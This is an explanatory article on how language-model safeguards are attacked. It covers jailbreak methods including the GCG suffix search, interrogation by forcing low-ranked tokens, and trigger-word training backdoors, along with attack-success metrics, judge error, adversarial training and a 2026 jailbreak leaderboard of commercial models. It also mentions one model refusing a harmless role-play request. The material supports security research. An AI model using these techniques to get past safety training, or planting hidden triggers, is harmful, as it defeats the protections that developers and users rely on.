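# Jailbreaks, Logit-Based Interrogation and Fine-Tuning Backdoors in Large Language Models

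## What does it mean to attack a language model itself?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse some requests. Security researchers have found several ways around that training, and three of them work on the model itself. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its training taught it to refuse. Interrogation extracts a refused answer by forcing the model to continue from a word that it ranked low. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular word, is present. All three depend on how a model generates text, a process that can be followed with simple arithmetic.

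### How a model writes

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, while other languages break up more: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a German title whose 12 words make 27 tokens. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

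P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example where the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is reduced to four words. The exponentials add up to about 7.49, and dividing each by that total gives the fourth column.

| Next word | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
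|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The software must then choose a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so it gives the same text every time, and that text is often dull and repetitive. Most systems instead sample a token at random according to the probabilities, so "that" comes up about once in twelve draws. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. Temperatures below 1 raise the top token's probability, as the last column shows, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

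The chosen token then joins the input, and the network computes a new distribution for the next position. If "all" was chosen, the text is now "So long and thanks for all", and the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77. This loop runs until the model produces a token that marks the end. The network computes each distribution from the text so far, regardless of whether the last token was the most likely one, a less likely one picked by sampling, or one that a third party inserted.

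### Where refusal comes from

The logits depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Pretraining first sets the weights using an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the network receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text above continues with "all", the penalty is 0.82; if it continues with "that", the penalty is 2.53. An algorithm makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the average penalty. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and some arithmetic. The penalty is calculated the same way for a recipe as for text the developer would not want the model to repeat.

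A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Instruction tuning trains the model further, with the same penalty, on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses, such as requests to translate a sentence or summarise an article. After this training, the model is likely to continue a question with an answer.

Preference training comes last. Each training example is now a request with two possible replies, one of them marked as better, usually by a person. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the request is for help with embezzling money, and the preferred reply is a refusal. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use such labels to train a second network, the reward model, and then adjust the language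 model step by step towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly on the preference data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups all of these methods as preference fine-tuning. Instruction tuning and preference training together make up alignment training in the broad sense, though some textbooks use "alignment" only for the last stage.

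Refusal is a learned tendency. Training has raised the logits of tokens that open a refusal and lowered those of tokens that open an answer, but since exp(z) is never zero, softmax still leaves the answer some probability. (Some products also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs.) In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small, old open model, and sampled 100 replies to each at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. For half of the requests, at least one reply satisfied a second model that judged how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal reading by hand put the figure nearer 42%. They suggest that alignment training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, but they offer this as a hypothesis because repeated sampling also produces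 incoherent text that a judge may accept.

### Three points of attack

A harmless example makes the three attacks easy to compare. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions on innocent subjects such as mathematics. Suppose someone asks such a model for 17 × 6, and the most probable first token of its reply is "Sorry".

A jailbreak changes the input and leaves the model's weights and its method of picking tokens unchanged. The attacker rewords the question or adds text around it until the logits shift and an answer ranks above a refusal beginning with "Sorry". People find such wordings by hand or use an optimisation program to search for them.

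Interrogation changes the model's output tokens and leaves the question unchanged. The interrogator lets the model generate its reply up to the point where it starts to refuse, called the intervention point. There, the interrogator looks down the ranked list of candidate next tokens and forces a lower-ranked one, such as "The". The model then continues from the new text, which now begins like an answer. A prefill, which is text that someone places at the start of the model's reply, also fixes output tokens, but writing one doesn't require looking at token scores.

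A backdoor changes the model's weights, and the attacker finishes the work long before anyone types a question. The attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data, such as ones in which sums are answered whenever the word "marigold" appears. The trained model then refuses arithmetic unless the prompt contains that word. The same method could instead teach a model to get sums wrong when "marigold" appears, which is worse for anyone relying on its arithmetic to make a decision.

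The terminology in this field is inconsistent. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, complain that earlier surveys list "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as two kinds of attack, even though the first is an aim and the second a technique. They instead divide attacks by whether they happen during training or to a finished model. Jailbreaks and interrogation are attacks on a finished model, while a backdoor is planted during training.

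Other attacks target the system around the model. An attacker might steal an account, misuse a tool, or hide instructions in an email that an assistant reads while summarising an inbox. These attacks can do great damage, but they exploit what the surrounding software trusts and permits, and they need different remedies from attacks on the model itself.

An attacker's options also depend on how much access he has to the model. Security researchers call access white-box when the attacker has the whole model, black-box when he can only send text and read replies, and grey-box when it falls in between (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*). For the three attacks here, it helps to divide grey-box access further.

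| Access | Jailbreak | Interrogation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Enough | Not enough | Enough to set off a trigger, not to plant one |
| Token scores (the top k next tokens and their scores) | Helps the search | Needed, along with a way to fix the next token | Not needed |
| Weights | Allows a search guided by gradients | Enough | Enough to plant one by further training |
| Training data | Not needed | Not needed | Enough to plant one |

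Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the access described in the third row, which includes the access in the first two. An attacker with only text access to a model can still gain some of the advantages of the third row by developing a jailbreak on another model whose weights they have and hoping it transfers.

### What counts as a success

Experiments on these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack gets the intended output according to some stated test. In jailbreak studies the "attempts" are usually requests, each of which may get several tries. Nguyen and colleagues write this common form as

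ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K]

Here n is the number of requests, yᵢₜ is the model's reply to request qᵢ on try t, and K is the maximum number of tries. The judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the bracket equals 1 if any try succeeds. A percentage from this formula means little without knowing the judge J and the number of tries K.

The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the reply for common refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if none appear. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight published attacks on three small open models. One of these attacks only translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. It had the highest success rate by keyword matching, at 96.0%, but the lowest, at 2.7%, when a second language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. The researchers read the 50 final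 replies from one of the three models and found that 31 had translated the request back into English without answering it, which is not a refusal but gives the attacker no new information.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had built a judge around exactly this distinction. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply refuses, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

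score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply full of nonsense. A vague answer with ratings of 2 and 3 scores 0.375. To check the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people label 1,361 replies from four models under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. Keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order (the correlation with the human ranking was −0.39).

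Judges differ in more than strictness, so adjusting for strictness alone can't correct their scores. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave a success rate of zero for an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, while the Qwen judge gave 37.3%. Nobody has yet checked the Qwen judge against independent human labels in this setting, so its 2.7% is still uncertain, though it is a better measurement than the 96.0%.

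Even a fairly accurate judge can invent a difference between two models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this with one line of algebra. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge passes, and FPR the share of failures that it passes by mistake. For one try per request, the expected result is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

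Suppose two models both have α = 0.5, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If the judge counts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes on the first model, the measured rate is 0.60. If it counts 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures as successes on the second, the measured rate is 0.46, even though the models are equally safe. Judges do make errors specific to one model. An earlier study noted that Claude 2.1 had a harmless way of replying that two different judges often mistook for compliance.

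Jailbreaks can also make a model worse at its job, which is a second reason why a reply that does not refuse may still not help. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) tested this on the models that had learned to refuse mathematics, where anyone can check the answers. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusal, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. More recent results are less reassuring. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions and kept the best of ten ways of asking. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that need long reasoning than on recall of facts, and a preliminary trial on a task with many steps still showed a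 loss of 40%. But when a strong model no longer refuses, researchers have less reason than before to assume that its answer is poor.

The remaining variable is K, the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. *Breaking Down the Defenses* (Chowdhury, Islam and colleagues, 2024) reports a finding by Huang and colleagues that varying the decoding settings alone could break the refusals of 11 models. Huang and colleagues also compared their method with an established attack that searches for a suffix, and reported success rates of 89% for theirs and 31% for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang's method was allowed 392 replies per request and the suffix attack only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment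 on Llama 2 models, the chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 0.2 across nearly all settings. Changing the settings helped mainly because it made the replies more varied, and the method sampled many of them.

Published success rates also tend to show an attack at its best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that studies report how far the best setting's success rate exceeds the average across settings, and what share of requests at least one setting breaks. A simpler check is to give the unaltered request as many tries as the attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks, drawing 50 replies to each from Llama 2-7B-Chat at a high temperature. They counted a success on 83% of the requests, against 88% for the best jailbreak in the original comparison, which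 used a similar but not identical judge. Some of the requests were hardly forbidden, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

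## In what sense is a jailbreak an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker deliberately alters to make a trained model give the output they want. By this broad definition, every jailbreak is an adversarial example. Most of the early research, however, dealt with image classifiers, which assign each picture a label such as "cat" or "car". There the term had the narrower meaning of an image changed too slightly to notice but given a plainly wrong label. Many jailbreaks are long and easy to notice, and the answers they produce may be correct. How far the comparison holds matters because researchers have spent more than a decade trying to defend image classifiers, with little success.

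### Small changes to images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They treated an image x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f assign that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

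Here ‖r‖₂ is the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they used an approximate search. It found a barely visible change for every network and every image they tried. Every photograph in one set was classified as "ostrich" after being slightly altered.

Random noise has a much weaker effect. When the researchers added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although the adversarial changes were only about one-sixteenth as large as the noise.

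Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the problem round. They fixed the size of the change in advance and looked for the change that does the most damage:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

J is the training penalty, or loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. θ stands for the network's weights, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The gradient of the loss lists how fast J rises as each pixel value increases, and a single pass back through the network computes it. An attacker can then move every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

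δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

At ε = 0.25, handwritten digits remain readable, but this one step raised a network's error rate on them from about 1% to 89.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a label's score, or logit, is a weighted total of the pixel values. If each of n pixels shifts by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.5 and 1,000 pixels, it rises by 5, which multiplies the label's odds by exp(5), or about 148, though no pixel has moved by more than a hundredth of its range. Real networks aren't simple weighted totals, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for small changes to add up in the same way.

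An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t can minimise the loss for t instead of maximising the loss for y. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents both versions, and attacks on language models adopted the targeted one.

### From pixels to tokens

A chat model has no label for "complied", so an attacker needs some other target. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the opening words of an agreeable reply. They left the request as it was, added a string of tokens called a suffix after it, and searched for the suffix that minimises

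L = −log p(target opening | request + suffix)

This is the same penalty that pretraining uses. The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For the model that refuses arithmetic, a target opening might have three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. The product is 0.0045 and the loss is 5.4. If a suffix raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, the product rises to 0.513 and the loss falls to 0.67. The model now starts with the target opening about half the time, and once it has started to answer, it usually continues.

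Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of an answer rather than the whole answer because a request has many acceptable answers, and a full answer written for one request would be useless as a target for the next. They also made the opening repeat the request, as in "Sure, here is the product of 17 and 6", because a search that targets only "Sure" might settle on a suffix that changes the subject to something the model will discuss.

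The objective is easy to write down but hard to optimise, because text is discrete. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input. A pixel can change by a small amount, such as from 0.50 to 0.51, but a token can only be replaced with a different token. Trying every suffix is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

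For a while this difficulty made aligned models look safe. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two existing search methods in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, published a month before Zou and colleagues' paper. Each method could change up to 30 tokens to make a model produce a few tokens of toxic text in the middle of a harmless conversation. The better method succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no alignment training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model fine-tuned to avoid such output.

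Either Vicuna was robust or the search was weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 that they knew had solutions because they had already tried huge numbers of inputs. The better method solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. It missed most of the solutions known to exist, so its results don't prove that Vicuna has none.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. Pixel values can be changed in small steps, so an attacker can follow the gradient from the reply back to the image. The attack worked every time on all four models they tried, including some built on Vicuna. The test was lenient, since it only checked whether a chosen toxic word appeared in the output. Still, alignment training had not removed the behaviour, and they conjectured that a better search over text would also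 produce it.

Zou and colleagues' method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), was that better search. It represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary, and treats those entries as if they could take values in between. For each position in the suffix, the gradient then estimates how much every possible replacement token would lower the loss. These estimates are rough because the gradient describes the effect of small changes to the entries, while a real swap changes two of them by a full 1. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist swaps. It runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, keeps the one with the lowest measured loss, and repeats the process.

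None of these steps was new. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also ranked swaps by gradient, but only for one position at a time, while GCG considers every position. This change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on a hard test in which Vicuna had to reproduce an exact string.

GCG can also optimise one suffix for many requests at once by summing their losses. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. The suffix succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

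They then took suffixes optimised only on two similar open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models whose weights they had never seen. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests on which each approach succeeded.

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
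| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Part of the increase in the last column comes from allowing more tries than the other columns do. Zou and colleagues point out that the figures for GPT-3.5 may also be high because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, and attacks tend to transfer well from a copy to its original. All five commercial models are long out of date, and the results are interesting mainly because this was the first automatic attack of its kind to transfer reliably.

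### What carries over from images

Jailbreaks and adversarial examples involve much the same optimisation problem, in which an attacker changes the input to a trained network to reduce or increase a loss. Both can also transfer between models. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with digits, examples made for one network caused error rates of between 2% and 87% on others. For two networks that differed only in the size of their layers, the rate was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while random noise about one and a half times as large caused no errors on either. GCG suffixes transferred just as unevenly. One theory, which Zou and colleagues take from work on images by Ilyas and colleagues, is that separate models learn the same fragile patterns because those patterns help with prediction. An attack that exploits such a pattern would then work on any model that has learned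 it.

Defences have had a similar history in both fields. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

However, optimisation works less well on text than on images. A short program can find better attacks on images than any person could, but GCG needs hundreds of thousands of trial runs to produce one short suffix for a language model, and people still do better. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while a group of human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than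 for an image classifier.

### Where the analogy strains

In image research, the limit ε on changes to the image guarantees that the correct label stays the same. If an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the label "dog" would be right and there would be no attack. Jailbreaks don't need such a limit, because the developer wants the model to refuse a harmful request however the user words it.

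Researchers disagree about whether this helps. Zou and colleagues count it as an advantage, because earlier attacks on text classifiers had to preserve the text's meaning, for instance by swapping only synonyms, and jailbreaks do not. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see it as a serious loss. With a fixed ε, two researchers can compare defences under the same conditions, and for some classifiers they can prove that no change within the limit will alter the label. If any text may be an attack, nobody can prove anything similar, and two studies may test different things. Zou and colleagues are right that the attacker's goal is clearer, but Rando and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a defender needs to know what to defend against.

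The attacker's goal is only partly clear, though. A computer can check whether a classifier's label is correct, but a harmful reply has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues describe a user who asks a model to repeat a forbidden sentence. The output breaks the rules, but the user already had the sentence. Researchers therefore have to rely on fallible judge models. GCG's target opening is also only a proxy for what the attacker wants, since a reply can begin with "Sure" and continue with nonsense.

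A jailbreaker also needs the model to work properly. Someone attacking an image classifier succeeds when it calls a panda a gibbon, but someone who gets past a refusal to do arithmetic still needs the right answer to 17 × 6. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) make this the main distinction between earlier adversarial examples, which cause a model to make mistakes, and jailbreaks, which bring out an ability the model already has. The loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured in jailbroken models is therefore a partial failure of the attack, whereas in image research it is the aim.

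### Jailbreaks in plain language

People write many jailbreaks in ordinary sentences, whereas GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish. Jailbreaks in ordinary sentences have no real counterpart in images, and the sum of many tiny changes doesn't explain why a reworded request works. Wei and colleagues propose two explanations, both based on how developers train the models.

They call one of them competing objectives. A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions, and to refuse certain requests. These objectives don't usually conflict, but a user can write a prompt in which they do. Suppose someone asks the arithmetic-refusing model for 17 × 6 and adds an innocent-looking instruction about how the reply should begin. Instruction tuning makes the model likely to follow that instruction. Once the reply has begun that way, pretraining makes the model likely to continue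 it, since text that opens like an answer rarely turns into an apology. Only the safety training favours a refusal, and its effect may be too weak to produce one, especially if it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply (a weakness known as shallow alignment).

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider variety of text than safety training does. Suppose the developers trained the model to refuse arithmetic questions, using only examples written in ordinary digits. A user asks for XVII times VI. The model learned Roman numerals in pretraining, so it can do the calculation, but its safety training included nothing like this question, so it answers CII instead of refusing.

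To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues used them to design new jailbreaks and tried 30 methods in all on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They labelled the replies by hand. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, which they took or adapted from the developers' safety tests. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. On GPT-4, three simple methods worked on 22%, 25% and 34% of the requests individually, and on 56% when combined.

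The more informative experiments changed one detail at a time. Telling GPT-4 how to begin its reply worked on 22% of the requests, but on only 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. A set of rules about wording worked on 25%, and the opposite rules worked on none. These comparisons suggest that the jailbreaks work because their instructions conflict with refusal, not just because they add text. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 32 requests, so 6% is just two.

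The best evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing a weaker model with a stronger one. When Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in a standard computer encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave unclear replies 91% of the time. GPT-4 understood the encoding well enough to give a forbidden answer to 34% of the requests, so its greater capability made it easier to attack in this way. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

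They had no access to the models' weights or training data, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. Later research is at least consistent with both explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that disguised requests had the highest overall success rate of the attack types tested and worked at least sometimes on every model. We would expect this result from mismatched generalisation, although the comparison was not designed to test that theory.

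### What the analogy predicts about adversarial training

Developers can respond to an attack by training on it. For images this is called adversarial training, and its goal combines the attacker's problem with the developer's:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error. Goodfellow and colleagues approximated this by counting ordinary images and freshly attacked ones equally in the training loss. Their network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left it between 86% and 91%, so the improvement depended on training with actual attacks. When an attack did fool the network, it was still very confident in its wrong answer.

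Later work on images found limits to the method. Nasr and colleagues write that networks trained on a fixed collection of attacks soon failed against new ones, while networks whose developers generated attacks during training became more robust, but only to the kinds of attack they had trained on. Zou and colleagues add that the best defences for images need a lot of computing power and make the classifier noticeably worse at its normal job, so hardly anyone uses them.

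If jailbreaks behave like adversarial images, three things should follow. Training a language model on a list of known jailbreaks should give little protection against new ones. Generating attacks during training should help, but mostly against similar attacks. This protection should also make the model somewhat less useful.

The language version is probably harder. The formula refers to "permitted" changes, and nobody can say which changes those are for jailbreaks. The inner search also takes much more computation, since a single gradient step is enough to attack an image but GCG needs many thousands of runs. A chat model does have one advantage over a classifier, because it can always refuse, but making it robust may also make it refuse harmless requests. Wei and colleagues saw this in 2023 with Claude v1.3. It resisted every role-play jailbreak, apparently because its developers had trained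 it to, but it also refused a harmless request inside a role play. Other kinds of jailbreak still worked on it, as we would expect from the analogy.

Nasr and colleagues' 2025 results support the prediction about fixed lists. Three of the 12 defences they tested had trained models on attacks prepared in advance, and none of the three withstood attackers who adapted.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran the most direct test of generating attacks during training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024; conference version 2025). They took models ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights and turned most of them into text classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam or deciding whether a film review is positive. They attacked the classifiers with GCG and two other methods that add a suffix, and counted an attack as successful when it turned a correct classification into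 a wrong one. Then they trained the classifiers on successive rounds of new attacks.

Size alone was not a reliable defence. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from nearly 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for one with about 12 billion weights. On spam, one model was easier to attack than another despite being more than 50 times larger. Adversarial training made the classifiers more robust, and larger ones needed fewer training examples but more computing power overall. Larger models were also often better at resisting a kind of attack they had not trained on.

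The attacker kept an advantage all the same. Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power an attacker needs to reach a given success rate as the developer spends more on adversarial training. The relation is roughly

attack compute = c × (defence compute)^s

where c is a constant and s was below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, a developer who spent four times as much on training would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. The constant rose with model size, however, so larger models were more expensive to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually become cheaper than attack. That is an extrapolation well beyond the models they tested.

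These experiments also used tasks with a correct label and attacks of a fixed form, the conditions under which the analogy with images works best. Under those conditions, adversarial training on a language model behaves much as it does on an image classifier. The experiments did not test it against a person who can write anything and wants a useful answer.

Research from 2026 has added more evidence about model size than about training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computing power they use, compared three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 and found that the benefit of a larger model depended on the type of attack. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, size did not predict robustness, and the ranking of the seven models depended on how success was judged. No test from 2026 seems to do for open-ended replies what Howe and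 colleagues did for classifiers.

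## How well do deployed models resist jailbreaks in 2026?

Many of the experiments described so far tested attacks on a model alone, often a small open one. A commercial assistant is a larger system, which may also include classifiers that screen messages, monitors that check the model's reasoning, and staff who close suspicious accounts. A robust model refuses harmful requests with nothing else protecting it, while a robust deployment keeps harmful answers from reaching the user, whichever part of the system stops them. In 2026 the best-protected deployments withstood a large collection of known jailbreaks, but some competitors did not. Government experts, however, report jailbreaking every model they have tested.

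### One test for four companies

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares four companies' flagship models. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of them carry the harmful request, for example by placing it inside a fictional document. The others add context, change the form of the text, or send a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) put together from techniques that tend to work.

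The 360 test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request and all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each combination on 8 requests in a domain. If it worked on at least 4, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least 12 of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

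| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; above about $14,000 |

The red-teamer's experience raised the share of combinations that proved universal from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weaker systems. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on existing weak points more effective but did not uncover new ones.

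One company's safeguards also varied between domains. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had no universal jailbreaks in any domain.

### What the dollar figures measure

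The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what the researchers spent on attempts divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which implies they spent about $3,700 in total. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for the cyber domain alone and presents $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain. The technical report contradicts the second claim, because neither set of combinations contained a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

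An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for someone who stops at the first success:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

This version allows about 100 attempts to confirm that a promising jailbreak is universal, and it treats near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery. It raises the price of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from $24 to $206. A jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581 in the four domains where the researchers found any. The prices depend heavily on the method, but Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, under every setting the researchers tried.

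The researchers found no successful jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could not calculate a price by dividing by the number of successes. If a search would produce three successes on average, the chance of finding none is exp(−3), or about 5%. They therefore calculated the price as if the sample had contained three successes, which gives roughly $14,000. They are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least that much, but only for an attacker who searches the same pool of techniques in the same way.

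The counts also depend on the judge. Three automated evaluators had to agree that a reply was compliant, relevant and specific enough. Measured against 600 replies that people had labelled, this combined judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly passed 2.3% of failures. With the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, a jailbreak that really worked on 80% of requests would have an expected score of only

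0.764 × 0.80 + 0.023 × 0.20 ≈ 0.62

and would usually fall short of the 75% threshold. To score 75% on average, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. The error rates may differ from one jailbreak to another, but the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. How often the judge misses successes on the strongest models is unknown. The labelled replies included 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review people found no real jailbreaks among them.

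Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Timm and colleagues argue that this matters little because jailbreaking stops reducing accuracy as models become more capable. That goes further than the study they cite, in which Zhu and colleagues still found some loss in their strongest model. But a small loss could hardly reverse a ranking in which one model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks and another has none.

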